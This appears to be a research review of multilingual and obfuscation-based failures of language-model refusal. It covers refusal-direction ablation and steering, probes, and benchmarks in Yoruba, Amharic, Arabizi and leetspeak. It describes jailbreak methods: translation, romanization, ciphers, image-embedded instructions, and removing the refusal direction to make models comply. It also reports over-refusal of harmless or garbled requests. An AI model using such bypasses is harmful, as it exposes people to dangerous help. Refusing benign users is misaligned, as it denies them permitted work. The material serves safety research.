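Garbled text can also make a safety system reject harmless requests. The clearest figures come from *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small guard model. On a Russian test set, the model wrongly flagged 69 of 4,234 clean harmless requests (1.6%) and 500 of 3,599 altered ones (13.9%). One alteration imitates the common accident of typing Russian with the keyboard set to another layout. Others imitate deliberate disguise, so the 13.9% rate does not measure accidental damage alone. The developers had trouble reducing the rate because changes that reduced either false flags or missed harmful requests on disguised text repeatedly increased the other.

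Filters that look for improbable text can also block harmless messages. When Maskey and colleagues added one to GPT-4o, the share of harmless texts the model decoded exactly fell from 90% to 10% with one encoding method. The filter blocked harmful and harmless text alike. It would probably also block a good deal of mojibake, whatever its content.

It is less clear whether chat models themselves refuse harmless requests because of typing errors. David and colleagues included harmless prompts, and the heavier errors changed the substance of Llama's answers to half of them. However, they counted changes in refusal only for harmful prompts.

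### Why tests of disguise do not cover mojibake

A disguised request usually comes with help in decoding it. In Maddula's test, the encoded requests included an instruction to decode the text and follow it, and Maskey and colleagues gave their models a worked example of each method. Someone whose message turns into mojibake doesn't know it, so they give no such help. The model has to notice the damage and interpret the text unaided, so it may understand less than it would in a cipher test.

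A developer can also train a model to treat disguise itself as a warning sign, and the model may then refuse encoded instructions without working out what they mean. Mojibake is text garbled by an encoding error, so it isn't evidence of what the writer wants. A model that treated it as suspicious would turn away many harmless users, while one that didn't would have to judge the request from whatever it could read.

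A cipher also preserves the whole message, while some accidental damage forces the model to guess at the original text. A wrong guess may turn a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

Most of these tests also started with English, which common encoding errors leave almost unchanged. In practice, the garbled text these errors produce (mojibake) would often be in languages in which small open models already refuse harmful requests less reliably than in English. Tests on disguised English cannot measure how the two problems combine.

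## What model activations show when refusal fails

A model that answers a harmful request in Sinhala may have missed the harm, or detected it and still failed to refuse. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They use open models because companies that sell access to a model rarely let outsiders read its activations.

A model passes each token through a few dozen layers. Each layer produces a new activation for the token, which is a list of several thousand numbers that researchers treat as a point in space. They usually read the activation of the last token in the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

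### Computing a harmfulness direction

Aziz and colleagues use the standard method. At one layer, they average the activations of many harmful prompts (a) and of many harmless prompts (b). They subtract one average from the other and divide by the length of the result, which gives a direction v of length 1:

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt x is the projection of its activation h(x) onto this direction. To compute it, they multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the results:

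s(x) = h(x) · v

The arithmetic is the same with two numbers as with several thousand. Suppose harmful English prompts have an average activation of (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. The table adds invented averages for a low-resource language.

| Prompts | Average activation | Score |
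|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| English, harmless | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Low-resource language, harmful | (3, 3.5) | 4.6 |
| Low-resource language, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

If the model refuses whenever the score is above 5.3, halfway between the two English averages, it will refuse a typical harmful request in English but answer the same kind of request in the low-resource language. Harmful and harmless prompts in that language still have clearly different scores, and a threshold of 3 would separate them.

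### Removing and adding a direction

A difference in scores does not prove that the model uses the direction when it decides whether to refuse. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They can remove the direction, which sets the score to zero and leaves everything else in the activation alone:

h ← h − (h · v) v

In the example, this turns (5, 6) into (0.32, −0.24). They can also add the direction with a chosen strength λ:

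h ← h + λv

With λ = 1, the harmful prompt in the low-resource language moves from 4.6 to 5.6, and the model refuses it. With λ = 4, the harmless prompt moves from 1.4 to 5.4, and the model refuses that too.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied both tests to refusal. They found that removing a single direction made open chat models stop refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Most later work on refusal in other languages builds on this result.

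Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals such as "I don't have that ability". Bin Safi also found that removing the direction computed from a language's usual script sometimes left refusals of romanized requests almost unchanged.

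Models can also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that shifting a model's activations along a harmfulness direction could make it interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing whether the model judged the instructions harmful.

### Refusal directions in 14 languages

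Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether models use the same refusal direction in different languages. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by using Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. The test set has 572 harmful prompts per language. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of these prompts in English and 56.6% to 82.9% in Yoruba.

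Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, typically raising compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages. Adding the English direction reduced compliance. On Gemma, compliance fell to zero in most languages but only halved in Yoruba, to 28%.

These models therefore rely on much the same internal signal to refuse in Thai as in English. Wang and colleagues attribute their frequent failures to refuse in other languages to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In English, the activations for the two kinds of prompt form distinct clusters, but in other languages the clusters overlap more. Harmful prompts that got past refusal lay between the clusters.

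Wang and colleagues measured the separation between harmful and harmless prompts with the silhouette score, which is higher when points are close to their own cluster and far from the other. English had the highest score on all three models, but among the other languages the score was a poor guide to safety. On Llama, Yoruba had a higher score than German (0.32 versus 0.22), yet compliance was 82.9% in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. They note that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is not well separated from the harmless prompts.

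A further experiment showed more persuasively that a prompt's position between the clusters affects refusal. The team averaged the activations of harmful prompts that had bypassed refusal, and subtracted the average for harmful prompts the model had refused. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts made 20% to 70% of them succeed, and subtracting it from those of successful prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them. The experiment doesn't show why a prompt falls between the clusters. The model might represent the request's harmfulness as uncertain, or represent the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal.

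### Lower scores in low-resource languages

To distinguish these possibilities, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, but Gemma's refusal rate fell much less than the average.

| Harmful prompts refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
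|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |

They computed a single harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal of harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero for Qwen and below 15% for Gemma and Llama. Wang and colleagues also derived their refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so the two groups are studying much the same thing under different names.

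They then used this direction to score prompts in the other 13 languages, and used AUC to measure how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above chance. In several cases, the scores separated the prompts well even though the model refused few of the harmful ones.

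Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the invented example. Adding the direction restored many refusals, and prompts in lower-resource languages needed more of it.

This is compatible with the overlapping clusters that Wang and colleagues found. A silhouette score uses distances across all the dimensions of an activation, most of which are unrelated to harm, so two clusters can overlap by that measure and still separate along a single direction.

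Adding the refusal direction restores refusals in Swahili, which shows that the model is still capable of refusing in that language. It doesn't show that the model had detected the harm by itself, because the added direction supplies the signal that might have been missing. Adding enough of it would also make a model refuse a harmless request in Swahili, such as one for a recipe.

### The calibrated classifier

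A better test is whether information already in the activations can identify which prompts to refuse. For this, Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that switches the intervention on and off:

1. Compute a separate harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, so that every prompt gets ten scores instead of one.
2. Train a logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the scores, on harmful and harmless prompts in those languages. Add 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and set the threshold.
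3. While the model is running, add the pooled direction if the classifier labels the prompt harmful, and remove it otherwise.

The model's weights do not change. The amount added is set in advance to the difference between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in the high-resource languages.

The main measure is selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

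The classifier averaged 54.5 across three models and six low-resource languages, on a scale where a model that refused everything would score zero. Aziz and colleagues compared it with two existing methods adapted to the same data, CAST and AdaSteer. CAST adds a steering direction when a prompt is similar enough to harmful ones, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two directions for each prompt.

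| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

The unmodified models had a selectivity of about 34. CAST did not improve this overall, and AdaSteer made the models much worse at telling requests apart. The classifier raised selectivity by about 20 points.

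Aziz and colleagues also tried the classifier without any examples from the target languages. The table gives the average selectivity for each model.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier, no target-language examples | Classifier, with target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The gains for Gemma and Qwen in the middle column are the strongest evidence in the study. The classifier had seen no harmful prompts in Khmer or Swahili, so it could only have been using information the models had already computed but not acted on. Llama's results got worse until the classifier had examples to set its threshold.

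The method also worked on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and related languages. The refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 68.1% on Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% on Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% on Llama. This test covered only harmful prompts, so it does not show how many harmless ones the models would refuse.

Aziz and colleagues report that the intervention did not reduce general ability, but their evidence is weak. They used a translated multiple-choice test in four of the languages, and the unmodified models answered only 23% to 35% of questions correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the test could not have shown much of a decline.

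The refusal rates also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 responses. Its errors were more often answers counted as refusals than the reverse. Wang and colleagues used a different judge and translated responses into English first. They found that Gemma complied with 56.6% of the Yoruba prompts, while Aziz and colleagues found that it failed to refuse 33.4%. This 23-point gap for the same model on the same benchmark suggests that such figures are not comparable across studies.

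A more basic problem is that GPT-4o-mini was told to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. In some of the cases that Aziz and colleagues describe as failures to act, the tested model may therefore have misunderstood the request or been unable to write a coherent reply.

### The lowest-resource languages

Wang and colleagues lean toward the view that models represent harmfulness poorly in some languages, while Aziz and colleagues lean toward the view that models represent it but don't act on it. The evidence favors Aziz and colleagues for Gemma in Swahili or Khmer, but it is much less clear for the languages in which models are least proficient.

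Qwen2.5 7B refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals gave no sign that it could tell them apart. The classifier nevertheless labeled 83.6% of the harmful prompts as harmful. Even after the intervention, Qwen refused only 32.2% of the harmful prompts, and the classifier had correctly flagged most of those it still failed to refuse.

This apparent failure to act may only mean that Qwen cannot write a refusal in Amharic. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers examined the output of several models and found severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen2.5's answers. A judge that counts garbled text as a non-refusal would record the same result for a garbled refusal as for a garbled attempt to comply.

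In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated Wang and colleagues' experiments with a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, and added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik to the dataset.

| Language | Complied with harmful prompts | Complied after adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
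| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova also computed directions from the Bashkir and Tajik prompts. Removing these did not increase compliance even in their own languages, but compliance there was already high. In English, where compliance started at 4.9%, removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 5.9%.

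These results suggest that Qwen represents harmfulness weakly in the two languages, but they don't show that the information is absent. Ivanova used the layer that worked best for English, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one several layers later, and the Tajik direction several layers earlier. Measuring only one layer can miss a signal that is strong in another.

Tajik is also an awkward example of an unknown language. It is close enough to Persian that speakers can largely understand each other, but it is written in Cyrillic. Aziz and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5 7B refused 67.0% of harmful prompts in Persian. Qwen may therefore have learned much of the language but fail to recognize it in another script, although this comparison involves two models and two judges. Ivanova machine-translated the prompts and checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish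 and Persian, so some of the translations, particularly the Bashkir ones, may have been poor.

Oppong and colleagues report the most pessimistic results. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English safety dataset. Native speakers corrected the machine translations and also rewrote them to fit local culture. The team then measured how much of the English refusal direction survived in each language. If e is the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations in English, and t is the same difference in the target language, then:

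retained component = (e · t) / (e · e) × 100%

In the invented example, e is (3, 4) and t is (2, 2.5), so 64% is retained. In the published results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the figure was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and 27% for Swahili on Llama. Six were negative, meaning harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results.

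A negative value is hard to reconcile with the high AUC that Aziz and colleagues found, especially since both studies include Amharic and Swahili. The studies differ in several ways, any of which could matter. Oppong and colleagues measured mainly at layer 16 for every model and used an English direction. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction had the most effect, which was layer 10 for Llama, and pooled ten languages. The prompts also differ, since Do-Not-Answer consists of questions and PolyRefuse mostly of blunt instructions.

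Oppong and colleagues interpret their results as a failure to connect harmful content to the safety mechanism, since the models seem to encode the harmful concepts. Part of their evidence is that the literal and culturally adapted prompts produced almost the same direction within each language, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical directions). But the similarity would be high even if the model did not encode the harm in either version, because the two versions have similar content and both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts.

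In one example, Mistral gave a coherent, harmful answer in Swahili. This is a better argument, because the model could hardly have done so without understanding the request. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that the tokenizer splits Amharic into small pieces, which may have distorted the activations before any safety mechanism acted.

### What a linear probe cannot prove

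A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. The harmfulness score with a threshold is one such probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe's high accuracy does not prove that the information affects the model's output. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the property of interest, and later layers may not use what it detects.

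*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from models that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contained objects, but these parts no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts influenced the answer, although the probe read the count poorly.

Examining a probe does not reliably show which features influence the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and disabled some of them in the model. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not the most influential. Disabling features chosen by both their match and how active they were changed the model's behavior nearly three times as often as disabling features chosen by match alone.

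The harmful prompts in PolyRefuse come from collections of requests about topics such as weapons and hacking, while the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. A direction that separates the two groups may therefore partly track topic. A model that recognized only the Amharic word for "bomb" might produce a high score even if it couldn't distinguish a request to build one from a request to report one. When Ifebi and colleagues used harmless prompts worded almost the same as the harmful ones, their probes performed close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

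Aziz and colleagues can partly answer this objection. Removing the direction they identified stopped refusals in high-resource languages, so the models use it there. But when a model already answers a harmful request in Amharic, there is no refusal to remove, so the same test cannot show whether the weaker signal in that language has any effect.

A failed probe is also inconclusive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a more complex probe may be able to recover information that a linear probe cannot find. The poor separation in Bashkir and the small retained components in Hausa therefore don't prove that the models lack a representation of harm in those languages.

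A further experiment could change the harmfulness signal for requests in a low-resource language, then ask the model whether each request is harmful, as well as checking whether it refuses. If the model's judgment changed, the signal would be part of how it understands the request. Neither Aziz and colleagues nor Ivanova asked their models for this judgment.

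## Whether models understand the requests they fail to refuse

As the earlier tests showed, a model that doesn't refuse may help with a harmful request, but its response may also be off topic or gibberish. Such a response can mean that the model didn't understand the request.

Bin Safi separated these outcomes for ten open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The test used 200 harmful requests from AdvBench and rewrote them in three ways, each of which helps rule out a different explanation:

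- Arabic into Arabizi, which has no standard spelling, so a model has to learn it from examples.
- Hindi into ITRANS, a scheme that converts Devanagari letters to ASCII characters by fixed rules. A model could work these out without seeing much romanized Hindi.
- English into Leetspeak, where poor knowledge of the language can't be the problem.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled all 12,000 responses, and native or fluent speakers checked a sample.

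| Response | Arabic script | Arabizi | Devanagari | ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% | 98.0% | 47.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% | 0.1% | 51.8% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

### Three counts of the same responses

In Arabizi, the attack success rate is 74.6% (100 − 25.4) if every non-refusal counts as a success, but 5.0% if only on-topic responses count. Even the lower figure overstates harm, because an on-topic response may contain only a safety warning or generalities.

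A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, therefore checked the on-topic responses for specific, usable harmful content. It found such content in about 15 of the 2,000 Arabizi responses, or 0.8%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of any model in any rewritten form, at 4.5% in ITRANS.

Across all six forms, 116 responses contained specific harmful content. Judging by the rates for individual models, about 50 came from rewritten requests and 66 from requests in their usual script. Rewriting removed most refusals but did not make harmful answers more common.

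Responses in this test were limited to 96 tokens, so some might have become harmful if they had continued. Bin Safi repeated part of the test with a limit of 256 tokens and found specific harmful content in 11 of 750 responses (1.5%). Even 256 tokens is only a few paragraphs, but this result gives no sign that the shorter limit hid a large amount of harmful content.

### Testing comprehension without asking for an answer

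Off-topic responses suggest that the models couldn't read the requests. To check this, Bin Safi used two tests in which the model doesn't have to respond to the request itself.

One test asks the model to convert the request back to its usual script and compares the result with the correct text. On ITRANS, five of six models produced output at least 0.5 similar to the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 97% of requests. Their average similarities ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. But conversion doesn't require comprehension, since someone who knew the Devanagari alphabet could do it without knowing Hindi.

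The other test is multiple choice. The model is given a rewritten request and four possible meanings, and the researcher reads the probability it assigns to each answer letter, so the model writes nothing and can't refuse. The wrong options are the requests most similar in wording to the right one. Each question appears four times with the correct answer in a different position, because small models often favor one letter. A result counts only if the model can reliably pick out an exact copy of a text, and 6 of 18 combinations of model and script failed that check.

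With the options in Arabic script, three Qwen models identified 76.5% to 85.5% of the Arabizi requests. They might have done this partly by matching sounds, so Bin Safi also ran the test with options in English. The table compares those results with how often the same models showed, by answering or refusing, that they had read the same 50 requests in ordinary use. It also adjusts for guessing, on the assumption that a model either knows the meaning or picks at random:

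share known = (share correct − 25%) / 75%

| Model | Correct choice | Adjusted for guessing | Answered or refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 42% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0% | 51% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0% | 51% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 41% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 34% | 20% |

The Qwen models clearly know more Arabizi than their ordinary responses suggest. The adjusted gap is only 9 points for Gemma and 14 for Llama. Multiple choice is also easier than open-ended reading because the options give hints.

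Recognizing a request made refusal more likely but far from certain. The models refused 18.0% of the requests they had identified when the options were in the usual script, and 8.1% of the rest.

Bin Safi's explanation is that the models can recover a meaning they don't normally use. Aziz and colleagues give a different explanation for low-resource languages. These models mostly wrote about something other than the request, whereas a model that had detected the harm but failed to refuse would probably have answered it.

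### Decoding the request before answering

If the missing step is working out the meaning, making the model do that first should bring refusals back. Bin Safi tested this on five models with 50 requests in each form. The model first converted the request to its usual script, then received its own conversion as a new request. These are the average refusal rates:

| Form | As rewritten | After the model's own decoding | In the usual script |
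|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33.2% | 67.2% | 92.8% |
| Leetspeak | 51.2% | 58.8% | 98.8% |
| Arabizi | 21.6% | 24.4% | 93.2% |

Decoding raised refusals of ITRANS for every model without any retraining, and Gemma 3 4B's rate went from 34% to 86%.

Refusal rates barely improved on Arabizi, and two of the five models refused less often than before. The models converted Arabizi much less accurately than ITRANS, with an average similarity to the correct text of 0.45 to 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.92. When a model misread the harmful word as an innocent one, it gave a harmless answer to the altered request. Llama 3.2 3B had the same trouble with Leetspeak, where its refusals dropped from 74% to 42%.

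The evidence that models can recover a request's meaning but don't use it is strongest for ITRANS, which few people use in everyday messages. In Arabizi, the models could often pick the right meaning from a list but couldn't write it out well enough to act on it.

### Models that read the script better

Bin Safi also removed each model's refusal direction for the usual script and counted how many refusals of rewritten requests turned into compliance.

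| Model and form | Refusals tested | Became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Arabizi | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Arabizi | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Arabizi | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Leetspeak | 41 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Leetspeak | 46 | 0% |

Removing a random direction had no effect in any of these cases. Bin Safi interprets the results to mean that when a model reads a script poorly, its few refusals come from the same mechanism as in the usual script, but when it reads the script well, as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B do with Leetspeak, its refusals depend largely on something else.

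The evidence for the second regime is weak. Removing Llama's English direction turned only 22% to 30% of its refusals into compliance even in ordinary English, so there was little effect to lose. For Gemma 2 9B in ordinary English, the effect was 93.5% by a word-matching measure but 26% by a judge model, which is no higher than the figure for Leetspeak.

Bin Safi warns that larger models may behave differently because they understand these scripts better. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the test, refused 74% of the Arabizi requests, more than any other model. It also produced 8 of the roughly 15 Arabizi responses with specific harmful content. A model that understands more of these requests can both refuse more of them and help with more of them. Bin Safi expects safety training in the missing scripts to be useful for such models.

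### A coherence filter that ignores the topic

Ifebi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their attack success rates on romanized text reflected genuine safety failures, because nearly every response passed their filter for incoherence. The filter checked length, language and characters but not topic.

Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench requests in romanized Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues reported a success rate of 99%. In Bin Safi's test, the model failed to refuse a similar share of requests (91%), but only 25.5% of its responses were on topic and 4.5% contained specific harmful content. Most of the successes that Ifebi and colleagues counted could easily have been off topic too, although the two studies may have romanized Hindi differently.

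### Deflection in African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of responses to translated requests, covering Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. It includes human-corrected translations of an English set of harmful requests, versions of the same requests adapted to African settings, and new requests written by people in Nigeria. GPT-4.1 labeled each response as harmful, a refusal or a deflection, which is any response that neither helps nor refuses.

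Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 78% in English to 63% in the African languages. Deflections rose from 6% to 20% and harmful answers only from 16% to 17%, so the average shift was almost entirely from refusals to deflections.

Some models had large increases that are not visible in the average. On the plain translations, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in English and 58% in Yoruba.

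| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Swahili | Harmful, Yoruba | Deflected, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 11% | 58% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 8% | 30% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 9% | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 0% | 8% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 1% | 7% | 8% |

Akinode and colleagues mostly interpret deflection as a failure to understand. Their test on harmless requests partly supports this. Averaged over eight models, deflections rose from 13% in English to 18% in Swahili, 31% in Amharic and 38% in Yoruba, even though the models had no safety reason to avoid answering.

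But a deflection can also be an evasive answer from a model that understood the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro certainly understands English, yet it deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English. Akinode and colleagues write that open models suffer considerably more from comprehension failures, but in their results closed models deflected more often, at 22% on average compared with 16% for open models.

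Mixing English into the requests reduced deflections, presumably because the models understood more. The average rate of harmful answers fell in all six models tested, by 0.9 to 7.9 points, so better comprehension led mainly to more refusals.

Three native speakers of each language (except Xhosa) also labeled responses from five models to the same 50 requests. The table gives their majority labels.

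| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Amharic had both the fewest harmful answers and the fewest refusals of these languages, and nearly two thirds of its responses missed the request. Counting only harmful answers would make it look like the safest language. Hausa had the most harmful answers, and its responses rarely missed the request, so most of its failures to refuse were real compliance.

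These labels also cast doubt on the main result. People called 33% of the responses harmful, while GPT-4.1 called an average of about 18% harmful for the same models and languages on the full benchmark. The 50 requests may have been harder than the rest, but GPT-4.1 also disagreed with the human majority on about a third of the responses that both labeled. Nobody labeled the English responses by hand, so the finding that harmful answers hardly increase outside English depends entirely on GPT-4.1's labels.

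### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, native speakers scored a sample of responses to 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They judged separately whether each response was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
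|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 47% | 1% | 18% | 41% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 13% | 6% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 0% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% | 0% | 60% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 34% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 8% |

Five of these models had similarly low refusal rates in Yoruba, but they were not equally unsafe. GPT-4o Mini became less safe. It still understood most of the requests, but its refusals fell by 46 percentage points and its harmful answers more than doubled. Qwen3 32B refused just as rarely but understood almost none of the requests, so it gave almost no harmful answers.

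Qwen3 understood 87% of the requests in Pidgin and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its rate in English. The 1% figure for Yoruba is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model would be if its Yoruba improved.

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and gave fewer harmful answers than it did in English. A model can evidently learn to read a low-resource language and remain safe in it, although the study could not determine which part of Gemini's training was responsible.

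The comprehension scores are flawed because the raters had to infer understanding from the response, and a bare refusal gives little evidence of it. Bin Safi's tests were designed to avoid this problem. GPT-4o Mini was rated as understanding only 50% of the English requests, close to the share it didn't refuse, though it surely understood English at least as well as Yoruba. The Yoruba scores are more reliable in this respect, at least for the models that almost never refused.

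"Harmful" is also a broad category here that includes overly positive generalizations about an ethnic group, so the 41% for GPT-4o Mini is not comparable with Bin Safi's rates for specific, usable content. Each figure comes from about 120 responses.

### Apparent safety from incomprehension

A count of refusals makes incomprehension look dangerous, while a count of harmful answers makes it look safe.

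*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) calls this false safety "safety-by-failure". They studied models that accept both images and text, in 12 languages. One of them, PALO, which is based on the older Llama 2 7B, gave unsafe answers to 6% of written harmful requests in Bengali and 4% in Urdu, compared with roughly a quarter to a third in the languages it handled best, such as English and Spanish. But PALO seldom refused the requests in Bengali or Urdu. Instead, it often described things that weren't in the image or repeated filler text.

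Qwen3-VL, a newer model with multilingual data throughout its training, had the opposite pattern. Its unsafe rate was lowest in English, at 3%, and reached 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali. Malik and colleagues argue that these gaps reflect real weaknesses in safety training, since Qwen3-VL can read the requests.

The researchers also put harmful instructions inside an image and asked the model to follow them. PALO's unsafe rate was as high as 35% when the instructions were in English but at most 4% when they were in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu script. It also refused almost none of the non-English versions, so it apparently failed to read them.

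Bin Safi disagrees with the broader claim that models fail to refuse because they cannot understand the request, since the models in the Arabizi tests could often recover the meaning. But Bin Safi didn't test PALO, and Malik and colleagues didn't give it a comprehension test without open-ended answers, so both could be right about the models they studied.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide between large international models and models built for one country. The study tested 37 models on disguised harmful requests from ten countries, in languages including English, French, Hindi and Arabic. The ten international models almost never gave irrelevant or incoherent responses, so their attack success rates reflect whether they helped or refused. Those rates ranged from 2.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3.

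Among the 27 local models, those with lower attack success rates tended to give more irrelevant responses (a correlation of −0.81). Choi and colleagues note that some of this correlation is automatic, because a response can't be in both categories. But four of the seven local models with attack success rates below 35% gave more irrelevant responses than refusals. The French model CroissantLLM seemed very safe, with an attack success rate of 8.0%, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test.

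### When the model can fetch web pages

In a chat, a model that misunderstands a harmful request usually produces something useless, but this is less true if the model can use tools. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that directly helped with the task. The language of the request changed, but the page stayed in English. The model had to decide whether to fetch the page, then write an answer.

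| Models | Fetched the page, English | Fetched, lower-resource | Harmful answer after fetching, English | Harmful, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3–14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Four closed models | 39.1% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 60.7% |

The small models understood fewer than half of the requests in the lower-resource languages (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole), compared with 99.2% in English, but they fetched the page anyway. Even when they hadn't understood the request, more than half of their answers after fetching were harmful, probably because the English page had supplied the content.

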